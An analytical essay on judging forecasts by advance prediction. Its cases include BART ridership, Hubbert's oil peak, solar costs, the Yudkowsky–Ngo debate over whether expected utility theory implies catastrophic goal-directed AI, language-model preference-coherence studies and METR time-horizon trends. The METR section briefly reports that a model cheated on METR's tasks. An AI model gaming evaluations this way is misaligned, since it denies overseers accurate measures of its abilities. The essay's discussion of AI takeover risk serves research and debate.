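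It is unclear how much modellers tune climate models. RealClimate (2016) discusses an article in which the climate scientist Isaac Held says it is fair to say that all models have been tuned to the twentieth-century record. The post replies that simulated warming over that century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 degrees across one generation of models, far too wide a range for precise tuning. This is a good argument, but it does not rule out looser tuning, in which modellers rework a model whose results look badly wrong.

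Steele and Werndl seem right about the logic, and Frisch about what to do when we can't carry out the calculation. We can't judge how much credit a tuned model deserves for matching the past unless we know how many different pasts it could have matched. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Akaike score is hard to apply to climate models because nobody has a clear count of their adjustable parts. The projections from the 1970s avoid this problem because nobody could have tuned them to warming that had not happened yet.

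Neither side's argument shows that a model will work in a much hotter world. A model tuned to a planet with ice on the Arctic Ocean may perform badly once the ice is gone. Some climate scientists believe they can learn almost nothing about such conditions from past temperatures. Steele and Werndl point out that holding back some of the data for testing would not help, because all of it comes from the same past.

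### A new railway and a new school subsidy

Economists have sometimes been able to forecast how people would respond to an option they had never had. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway around San Francisco, opened in 1972. Before it opened, Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed commuters and estimated how much the time and cost of a journey affected their choice between driving and taking the bus. They then described the new trains in the same terms. In the simplest version of McFadden's model, the probability that someone chooses option $i$ is

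$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

where $V_i$ is a score that falls as the journey becomes slower or more expensive.

If driving has a score of 0 and the bus −1.5, 82 per cent of commuters drive and 18 per cent take the bus. If a train with a score of −2 is added, the model forecasts that 74 per cent will drive, 16 per cent will take the bus and 10 per cent will take the train. The model's untested core assumption was that the train would take the same fraction of drivers as of bus passengers. If commuters see the train as a better sort of bus, it will take mostly bus passengers instead, and a survey from before the train existed can't show which will happen.

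In his Nobel lecture, McFadden reported that the official forecast had predicted BART would carry 15 per cent of commuting trips. His team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure was 6.2 per cent. He admitted that they had been lucky to get so close, given their margin of error, but the official forecast was still more than twice the true figure. *BART's First Five Years* (1979), an official study, found that the 71-mile system carried about 140,000 passenger trips a day, fewer than widely predicted, and attributed the shortfall partly to optimism.

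Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin published a more controlled test in 2006. The Mexican government had begun paying poor rural families whose children attended school. It chose at random which of 506 villages would start first, leaving 186 as a comparison group. Todd and Wolpin built a model of how parents decide whether to have children and whether to send them to school, and fitted it without using any data from after the payments began. They then forecast the effect of the payments and compared the forecast with the results of the experiment.

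The model could forecast the effect of a school subsidy without data on one because children who attend school give up wages, and those wages varied among families. A payment for attending school reduces the financial advantage of work, much as a lower wage would, so the model could use the effect of wage differences to forecast the effect of the subsidy. Its forecasts tracked the experimental results. Other economists had already published estimates of the subsidy's effects, so this was a use-novel result and not an advance prediction.

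Todd and Wolpin then used the model to look for a better subsidy. They forecast that moving money from the early grades, which nearly all children attended anyway, to the later ones would increase schooling for about the same cost. Although the experiment had not tested this schedule, it had tested the model's ability to forecast how families respond to a subsidy. This gives us more reason to believe the new forecast than a good fit to data on families without subsidies would.

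### Oil and solar power

M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist who worked for Shell, forecast in 1956 that US oil production would rise to a peak and then fall. He drew bell-shaped curves of annual production, on which the total area has to equal all the oil that companies will ever extract. In later work he used the logistic curve, the same one that described the outbreak with a ceiling. If $Q$ is the oil extracted so far and $K$ is the total, annual production is

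$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = rQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{K}\right)$$

where $r$ is the initial growth rate. Production peaks when half the oil is gone.

Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak in about 1965 if the country's recoverable oil totaled 150 billion barrels, and in about 1970 if it totaled 200 billion. Production did peak in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades, which made him famous. Then companies learned to extract large amounts of oil from shale using horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, and by 2018 the country was producing more than it had in 1970.

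If we treat $K$, the total amount of oil that can be extracted, as an input rather than part of the model's structure, we could say that Hubbert's curve was right and his estimate of $K$ was too low. Hausfather and colleagues could correct for wrong inputs because scientists have estimates of forcing that do not depend on the temperature record being explained. Nobody can measure $K$ until companies stop producing oil, and it depends on prices and technology. A defender of the curve could therefore explain any new rise in production by raising $K$. Defenders can also fairly say that Hubbert was forecasting only conventional oil, but that does not help anyone who used the curve to forecast the country's oil supply.

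Forecasts of solar power erred in the other direction, by being too pessimistic about cost. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a 2022 paper by Rupert Way and colleagues, examines 2,905 projections, from large structural models of energy and the economy, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and no projection was as high as 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, that rate reduces the cost by 80 per cent, compared with 23 per cent at the average projected rate.

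Way and colleagues blamed assumptions that the modellers had added, such as a minimum cost below which solar power could not fall and limits on how fast it could spread. They preferred a trend model called Wright's law, in which cost depends on the total amount ever produced:

$$C = aX^{-b}$$

$C$ is the cost of one unit, $X$ is cumulative production, and $a$ and $b$ are free parameters. Every doubling of cumulative production reduces the cost by the same percentage. For solar power the reduction has been roughly 20 per cent, which makes $b$ about 0.32.

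Solar power was already a success when the forecasts were made, so a good fit to its history would prove little. The forecasts were stronger because their likely errors were estimated from backtests on more than 50 technologies. The law does not imply that everything will get cheaper. Nuclear power has not fallen in cost as solar power has, and fossil fuel prices have shown no clear long-run decline.

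Wright's law still shares an assumption with the economist's inflation line. When production grows at a steady rate, cumulative production and time increase together, so it is hard to tell which of them makes the technology cheaper. A government that subsidises solar panels to bring costs down is assuming that more production lowers costs. If costs would have fallen anyway, the subsidy buys panels but has much less effect on their price.

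### What went with success

Reasoning about causes predicted inflation and the climate better than extending past patterns did, but it did worse for solar power. Whether a model is structural is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it. It seems to matter more whether researchers had already seen the model's central relation hold in varied conditions. Physicists could measure how CO2 absorbs radiation in a laboratory. McFadden's commuters faced many combinations of time and cost, and the Mexican families faced many different wages. The assumptions of a fixed total of recoverable oil, in Hubbert's model, and of a minimum cost for solar power had much weaker support, and both failed when technology improved.

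Some of the new conditions also resembled familiar ones, which probably helped. A train is another way to get to work, and a school payment is similar to a change in wages. But this pattern comes from a few cases whose outcomes were already known, so it is also an accommodation and deserves the same suspicion.

These cases are also famous, and people mostly remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. In his 1956 paper, Hubbert also forecast that world oil production would peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. The world produced about twice that much in 2000 and production kept rising, but this forecast is much less well known than his forecast for the United States.

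Rail forecasts look much less accurate when failures are counted along with successes. Voulgaris (2019) describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of all ten federally funded urban rail projects then running in the United States. Forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65 per cent. McFadden's success with BART did not lead to reliable forecasts for the same railway. Irvin Dawid's *Why was BART's Ridership Forecast for Millbrae Station So Wildly Off-Base?* (2017) reports that planners in 1995 forecast 16,500 weekday riders for one new station, which had 7,000 fourteen years after it opened.

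Voulgaris explains that the government at first ranked rail proposals by their forecast ridership relative to cost. This gave planners who wanted their project built a reason to be optimistic, but the ranking would have led to disappointing ridership even if they had all been honest. Suppose ten proposed lines cost the same and would each attract 10,000 riders a day. Planners forecast 15,000 for half of them and 5,000 for the other half. The forecasts are right on average, but the government builds the five lines with the high forecasts, and all five fall short. People who use forecasts to choose what to build, or which forecaster to believe, tend to select for forecasting errors as well as for good ideas.

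## The dispute over expected utility theory and AI

Climate modellers could rely partly on laboratory measurements. Some forecasts about advanced AI start instead from expected utility theory, and people disagree about whether anything seen so far has tested it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about this in 2021, in a written conversation about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky has warned for many years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and he uses the theory to explain why a capable AI system would pursue goals at all.

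### The theory and the money pump

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, give two conditions that preferences must meet before anyone can represent them this way. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When the result of an option $L$ is uncertain, an expected utility maximiser values it at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

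$$U(L) = \sum_o P(o \mid L)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a sunny day at the beach has a utility of 10, a rainy one 0 and a day at home 6. With a 70 per cent chance of sun, the beach has an expected utility of 7, so it is better than staying at home. With a 50 per cent chance, its expected utility is only 5, so staying at home is better.

The money pump is an argument for obeying such rules. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap her drink for one she prefers. She starts with tea and pays to swap it for juice, then the juice for coffee, then the coffee for tea. She now has tea again and is three pennies poorer. Yudkowsky extends the argument to beliefs, because an agent that weighs possible futures inconsistently can also lose money.

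The money pump argument has limits. Someone with cyclic preferences loses money only if a trader discovers the cycle, and the tea drinker could refuse to keep swapping. The argument also counts only against cyclic preferences, so the averaging rule needs further arguments.

### From the theory to a forecast

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, which get their abilities from training rather than from rules programmers write. Yudkowsky expects that if developers train a large network until it can solve many new kinds of problem, it will learn to weight features of outcomes and the ways the future might go. It will then roughly multiply these weights to choose between conflicting plans. He calls this consequentialism, or "navigating a path through time". The system need not describe its own thinking in these terms, and people usually don't either.

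He thinks the Apollo programme is better evidence for this than anything in economics. Evolution trained our ancestors to survive on the savanna, and their descendants went to the moon. In his view, the pattern behind goal-directed behaviour is simple, so it can carry over to situations very different from the old ones. An AI system trained on one set of problems could likewise become good at pursuing outcomes in general. If it were capable enough and pursued outcomes its developers did not want, the result would be catastrophic.

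### The demand for new predictions

Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. He accepted that a fit to known facts is evidence, but thought that people who find an elegant theory matching what they already know tend to overestimate that evidence. He thought falsifiable predictions were close to the only reliable protection against this mistake. He also expected a deep theory to have uses that nobody had thought of, as probability theory did. He said it would be very strange if a theory used to make such strong claims about future AI could not help us understand anything we can already check.

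Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions are so basic that everyone knew them already. It predicts that people want some things more than others, expect their actions to have effects, and will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He argued that a critic who calls that common sense and not an advance prediction has forgotten that, without evolution, organisms might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

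He also said that we have only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and we have already seen what both can do. People who refuse to reason from these examples will still have expectations about AI, based on theories they haven't stated.

Yudkowsky claimed less confidence than he would have in a theory that had made detailed, correct predictions in advance. He would cite thermodynamics to dismiss a proposed perpetual motion machine, but about AI he said only that things look a certain way and that we should watch for surprises. He was still fairly confident. When Ngo asked how likely an unexpected development was to save us, Yudkowsky put the chance below 10 per cent, largely because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of one.

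### What the known facts support

Yudkowsky is right that known facts can test a theory, as the old coin tosses did. His example from evolutionary psychology works because the fact would be surprising if evolution had not shaped our minds. But people who doubt his forecast about AI may believe that evolution made humans goal-directed and that training could give an AI system many skills without any consistent aim. The moon landing is about equally probable on his view and theirs, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. The two examples also overlap, since natural selection produced humans.

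AI training may differ from evolution. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, because they had no culture in which knowledge could accumulate. Humans gained a great deal once they had such a culture. AI systems train on human culture from the beginning, so later systems can't make the same leap by acquiring it.

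It is also hard to say what human behaviour would have contradicted the theory. Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour, and Yudkowsky suggested that honour might be a way of reaching some further outcome. Ngo pointed out that people don't experience their instinct against killing as a means to anything. Yudkowsky called this a defect in people's self-understanding, not a departure from consequentialism. He may be right in both cases, but if we can interpret every refusal and every taboo as the pursuit of some outcome, it isn't impressive that human choices fit the theory.

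Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky said that any theory can seem to fit the past if someone derives its predictions incorrectly, and Ngo replied that whether Yudkowsky had derived them correctly was the point in dispute. Advance predictions are useful here because outsiders can check them without following every step of the derivation. Yudkowsky gives them some weight too. In a later conversation, he counted the abilities of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as some evidence for Dario Amodei's view of AI progress, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about it.

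### Three questions in one

The debate combines three questions: whether expected utility theory is true, whether it describes AI systems, and whether Yudkowsky's forecast follows from it.

The theory is mathematically true, in that anyone whose preferences meet its conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. But we can't learn from the mathematics which things in the world meet those conditions. Yudkowsky made a similar point to readers after the conversation appeared. He thought Ngo should ask how we know that a real system will be close to the abstraction. He compared asking whether the abstraction is powerful to asking Newton to prove that calculus is powerful.

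Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything outside a few artificial cases. He compared the argument, with deliberate exaggeration, to applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows. One reader thought sceptics should have to identify a relevant difference between AI and the cases the theory covers. Ngo disagreed, because people have also proposed grand theories linking AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and cultural evolution, and we shouldn't accept every such theory just because no one has refuted it. His objection seems right for people who can't examine the theorist's reasoning themselves.

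Even if AI systems become expected utility maximisers, they won't necessarily be dangerous. An agent can meet the theory's conditions whatever it wants, even if it wants to obey its operators or switch itself off. The forecast needs further premises about which preferences training produces, how capable the system becomes and whether people can stop it. It also needs the premise that nothing else will make the argument irrelevant first.

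Yudkowsky had already made one mistake of this kind in his 2008 debates with the economist Robin Hanson. He emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and so becomes better at making the next improvement. Developers instead made rapid progress by training systems with far more computing power. Yudkowsky says his argument was not false about its own subject, but "other things were also true and those things happened first". He adds that he meant it to explain how AI would go far beyond a certain level, not how it would reach human ability.

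Ngo objected that a forecast includes the unstated premise that nothing else will matter more than its subject. If that premise is false, an argument that is correct about its subject is still wrong about the future. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such premises explicitly. They still disagreed about what to conclude. Ngo thought that anyone who had known in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have been less confident that recursive self-improvement would be important, even without knowing what the revolution would be. Yudkowsky thought another revolution was quite possible, but saw no reason to expect one that would help in a particular way.

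The possibility of a surprise can reduce confidence in a forecast of catastrophe even if the surprise wouldn't reliably prevent it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent if nothing unexpected happens and 50 per cent if something does. If the chance of a surprise is 40 per cent, the overall chance of catastrophe is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 74 per cent, which is still alarming but well below 90.

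### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, responded to the conversation with a prediction derived from the theory, which he offered in advance because he had not seen any results that tested it. Bacteria can often convert substance A into substance B and B back into A, because sometimes they have plenty of one and sometimes plenty of the other. A cell that ran both conversions at once would burn energy and end up where it started, like the tea drinker with her pennies.

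Wentworth extended this to the cell's whole network of reactions. He predicted that, at any given time, we should be able to assign a value to every substance so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose B is scarce and worth 5, A is worth 3, and each reaction uses energy worth 1. Turning A into B uses ingredients worth 4 to make a product worth 5, so the cell can allow it. Turning B into A uses ingredients worth 6 to make a product worth 3, so the cell should suppress it. The prediction fails if no set of values fits the reactions that biologists observe. He also sketched a version for stored resources such as fat, whose value should be a weighted average of their values in the environments the organism may face.

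Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, we would probably discover that the cell was doing something useful that we hadn't understood. Adam Shimi, another researcher, worried that no failure would then count against the theory. Wentworth replied that this second claim was falsifiable too. If biologists investigated the anomaly and found nothing new, that would be very strong evidence against expected utility theory. Another reader gave the example of an engine that seems to be more efficient than thermodynamics allows. It would be sensible to look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics, although enough such engines should eventually change our minds.

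Astronomers did much the same when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, but they knew where to look for the missing planet, whereas a biologist could search a cell indefinitely for a hidden benefit. Wentworth's reply would be more convincing if he had listed in advance which benefits would count. He partly did so when he warned that the simple version would often fail for cells' signalling networks, where cells burn energy to respond quickly.

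Ngo called the example very useful and thought collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to settle the disagreement. But a successful prediction would do little to support the forecast about AI, because natural selection works against waste, and a biologist who had never heard of utility might predict much the same thing. Wentworth also noted that a system can have consistent utilities without being a consequentialist. A bacterium could waste nothing without making plans, whereas Yudkowsky's forecast is about systems that plan.

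### Tests on language models

Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, allow a more direct test. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 of them which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot, and presented each pair in both orders. They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The rate fell as the models became more capable, to below 1 per cent for the largest. More capable models also gave each gamble a value closer to the average value of its possible outcomes.

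This looks like a successful advance prediction by Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that training would produce AI systems that weigh outcomes, but it favours his view only slightly. The models learned from human writing, in which people often rank outcomes in similar ways. A model that simply got better at imitating this writing would probably also produce fewer cycles.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports very few cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. But all except one of the openly available models showed some tendency to pick the first option. The models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding another option should not change the odds between two existing ones. McFadden's simplest model of commuters relied on the same rule.

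People don't always act on the preferences they state, and language models may not either. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation came from weaker models that often chose an option because of its position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was −0.43, which could easily be due to chance. For choices between professional tasks, the correlation was weaker, at −0.25.

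Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choosing an option by its position is also incoherent. This is a fair way to measure coherence, but a model that stops favouring the first option has not necessarily acquired any goals.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether the function extends to new choices. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. In an invented example, a river might be too polluted to touch in the first version and clean enough to drink in the last. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should never choose the river less often when it is cleaner.

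The models met this standard in 59.5 per cent of comparisons on average, although they put the versions themselves in the right order 97 per cent of the time. Larger models did not do consistently better, as the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show. Letting a model reason before it answered helped at every size.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
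| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The standard is harsh because a single small dip counts as a failure, even if the model's choices mostly move in the right direction, as they usually did. But a model that makes the same choice whatever the state of the river passes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed notably little between versions, had the highest score, 80.1 per cent.

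Yudkowsky's forecast also requires preferences to affect what a system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each entry would fund.

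Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but their work did get worse when the prize would go to a harmful cause, so they did not ignore the prize altogether. The experiment suggests that these models, at least, can rank outcomes consistently without being much motivated by that ranking.

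Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reach a conclusion that conflicts more directly with Yudkowsky's. They divide a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}}$$

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0 for incoherence, and one whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer, including when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

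Critics, including RobertM in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, replied that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. Suppose one model has an error of 100, of which 50 is variance, and a better model has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance. By this measure, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, even though the better model makes far fewer inconsistent errors. A reader of the post wondered how models could be growing less coherent while the industry works to keep them on task for longer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

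Some people would set all these results aside. According to a comment on *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment*, critics who cite current models miss the point, because the forecast concerns much more capable agents. This may be true, but anyone who dismisses the failed tests for this reason must also give up the falling rate of cycles as support for the forecast. The case for it would then depend on natural selection, humans and the derivation that Ngo questioned.

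## Choosing the curve for AI capability trends

A forecaster who distrusts arguments from theory can extend a measured trend instead. The best-known trend in AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. In 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending this trend assumes that the doubling will continue at the same rate.

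### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a program, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

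Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For each system they fitted a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success on a task that takes people time $t$, and $h$ and $\beta$ are free parameters. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. The value of $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the system should succeed on 80 per cent of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of attempts at four-hour tasks.

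Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days (95 per cent interval 166 to 240). Extending the line gives a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about mid-2029.

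A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the horizon does not show how long a system can work alone. The system's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, not its chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

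The tasks also differ from most paid work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times were used to measure their length were new to them. On a few real jobs from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the less messy ones.

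### Three curves with the same past

Suppose the horizon has just doubled in four months. On an exponential curve every doubling takes four months, so ten doublings, which multiply the horizon by 1,024, take 40 months. On a superexponential curve each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the reduction is 10 per cent, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$4\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 40\,(1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

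Ten doublings then take 26 months. The total stays below 40 months for any number of doublings, so the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months, when the exponential curve reaches 1,024 times its starting value. This is less absurd than it sounds, because Kwa and colleagues accept that a future system could technically have an infinite horizon, and the AI 2027 timelines model gives superexponential growth an important role.

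The horizon might also level off. The next table adds a logistic curve, like the one for the outbreak, with a ceiling at 64 times the starting value. Each entry shows how many times longer the horizon has become.

| Months from now | Levelling off | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 8 | 10.5 |
| 24 | 32 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 | 57 | 512 | 3.8 million |

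After a year, the superexponential curve is only about 1.3 times as high as the exponential one, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 170 to 729 minutes, a more than fourfold range.

Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors for different systems tend to be correlated. If METR chose easy tasks, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would be about right. They are therefore more confident in the slope of the line than in any one point. This is a good reply to the claim that the growth is an illusion, but it is less helpful for choosing between curves, which requires comparing the early slope with the recent one. Short tasks largely determine the horizons of the early systems and long tasks those of the recent ones,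 so an error in the long tasks alone could bend the line.

### The starting year and the doubling time

METR's January update revised the set of tasks and increased it to 228. The doubling time depends heavily on the year the calculation starts. The growth in the last column is simple arithmetic from the revised figures.

| Systems released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Implied growth in a year |
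|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

A superexponential curve predicts the shorter doubling times seen in recent years, but a single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one around 2024 would produce much the same table. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, that year. Doubling times will keep shrinking if the curve is superexponential, but they may stay where they are if there was only a single switch.

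Part of the change came from the tasks. For systems released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days when METR changed the tasks, although most of the systems were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new set an improvement. But a forecaster who switched from the old set in December to the new one in February would have changed the forecast without learning anything about AI progress.

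### Where the tasks run out

To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks the system can do and tasks that are too hard for it. By early 2026, METR had few hard tasks left. After it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that the interval for its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned readers to take seriously his colleagues' description of the measurement as extremely noisy.

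In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the success curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and left Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Excluding publicly available tasks would have lowered its horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the scores had improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length when there are few long tasks to constrain it.

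No task in the set is longer than 30 hours. METR lists 31 tasks at eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR found that about 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates.

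An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's tasks in May. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. METR now warns that measurements above that length are unreliable with these tasks. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated, and its horizon depended on whether METR counted cheating attempts as successes, counted them as failures or left them out.

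Longer tasks would help, but they might not show which curve is right. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

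They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far, but they see no reason to expect tasks longer than those in the current set to follow the same pattern. If day-long and week-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement would take the horizon from a day to a week, and the growth would look superexponential. If difficulty rose steeply beyond a day, steady improvement would look like levelling off. The shape of the curve depends partly on the tasks, and nobody has built most of the longer tasks needed to determine it.

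### Forecasts of levelling off

Kwa and colleagues did not fit a logistic curve for their main result because they considered it essentially impossible, without signs of slowing, to say when the horizon would level off, if it ever did. The health agency had the same problem with its early outbreak counts. METR goes further in its list of results and calls the logistic a poor fit. That seems too strong, since a logistic with a high enough ceiling fits as well as the exponential.

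Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's original results for 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. They found that growth had already started to slow on 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. Their curve has an extra free parameter, which the Akaike score would penalise. They also chose its parameters to minimise the squared error in minutes, whereas METR's line minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a 10 per cent miss on a 170-minute horizon adds 289 to the squared error, while a 100 per cent miss on a five-minute horizon adds only 25. A curve fitted this way will follow the last few systems closely, and the first few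 will have little effect on it.

Their curve also implied a ceiling that could be checked against later models. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes that August. A curve with its turning point between them in June should therefore level off somewhere between three and five hours. Even doubling GPT-5's horizon and adding the 55 per cent by which METR's revision raised it gives a ceiling of only about seven hours. The bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. That measurement is rough, but it still counts heavily against this version of levelling off.

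Ge and colleagues put more effort into a second model, which treats capability as the product of two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the quality of the basic language model and $r$ is the quality of the reasoning added by later training. Both $b$ and $r$ follow logistic curves, with fitted turning points in November 2024 for $b$ and June 2026 for $r$. Because one speeds up as the other slows down, their product can look exponential for years. The combined forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

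Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came too early to test this model, and by the time its forecast diverged from the exponential, METR's tasks could no longer measure the best systems. Ge and colleagues also say that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep growth going. This is reasonable, but it could become an ad hoc way to rescue the model unless someone specifies beforehand what would count as a breakthrough. Their stated aim is to show that existing forecasts are fragile, not to provide a rigorous forecast of their own, and their paper achieves that.

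### The results of November 2026

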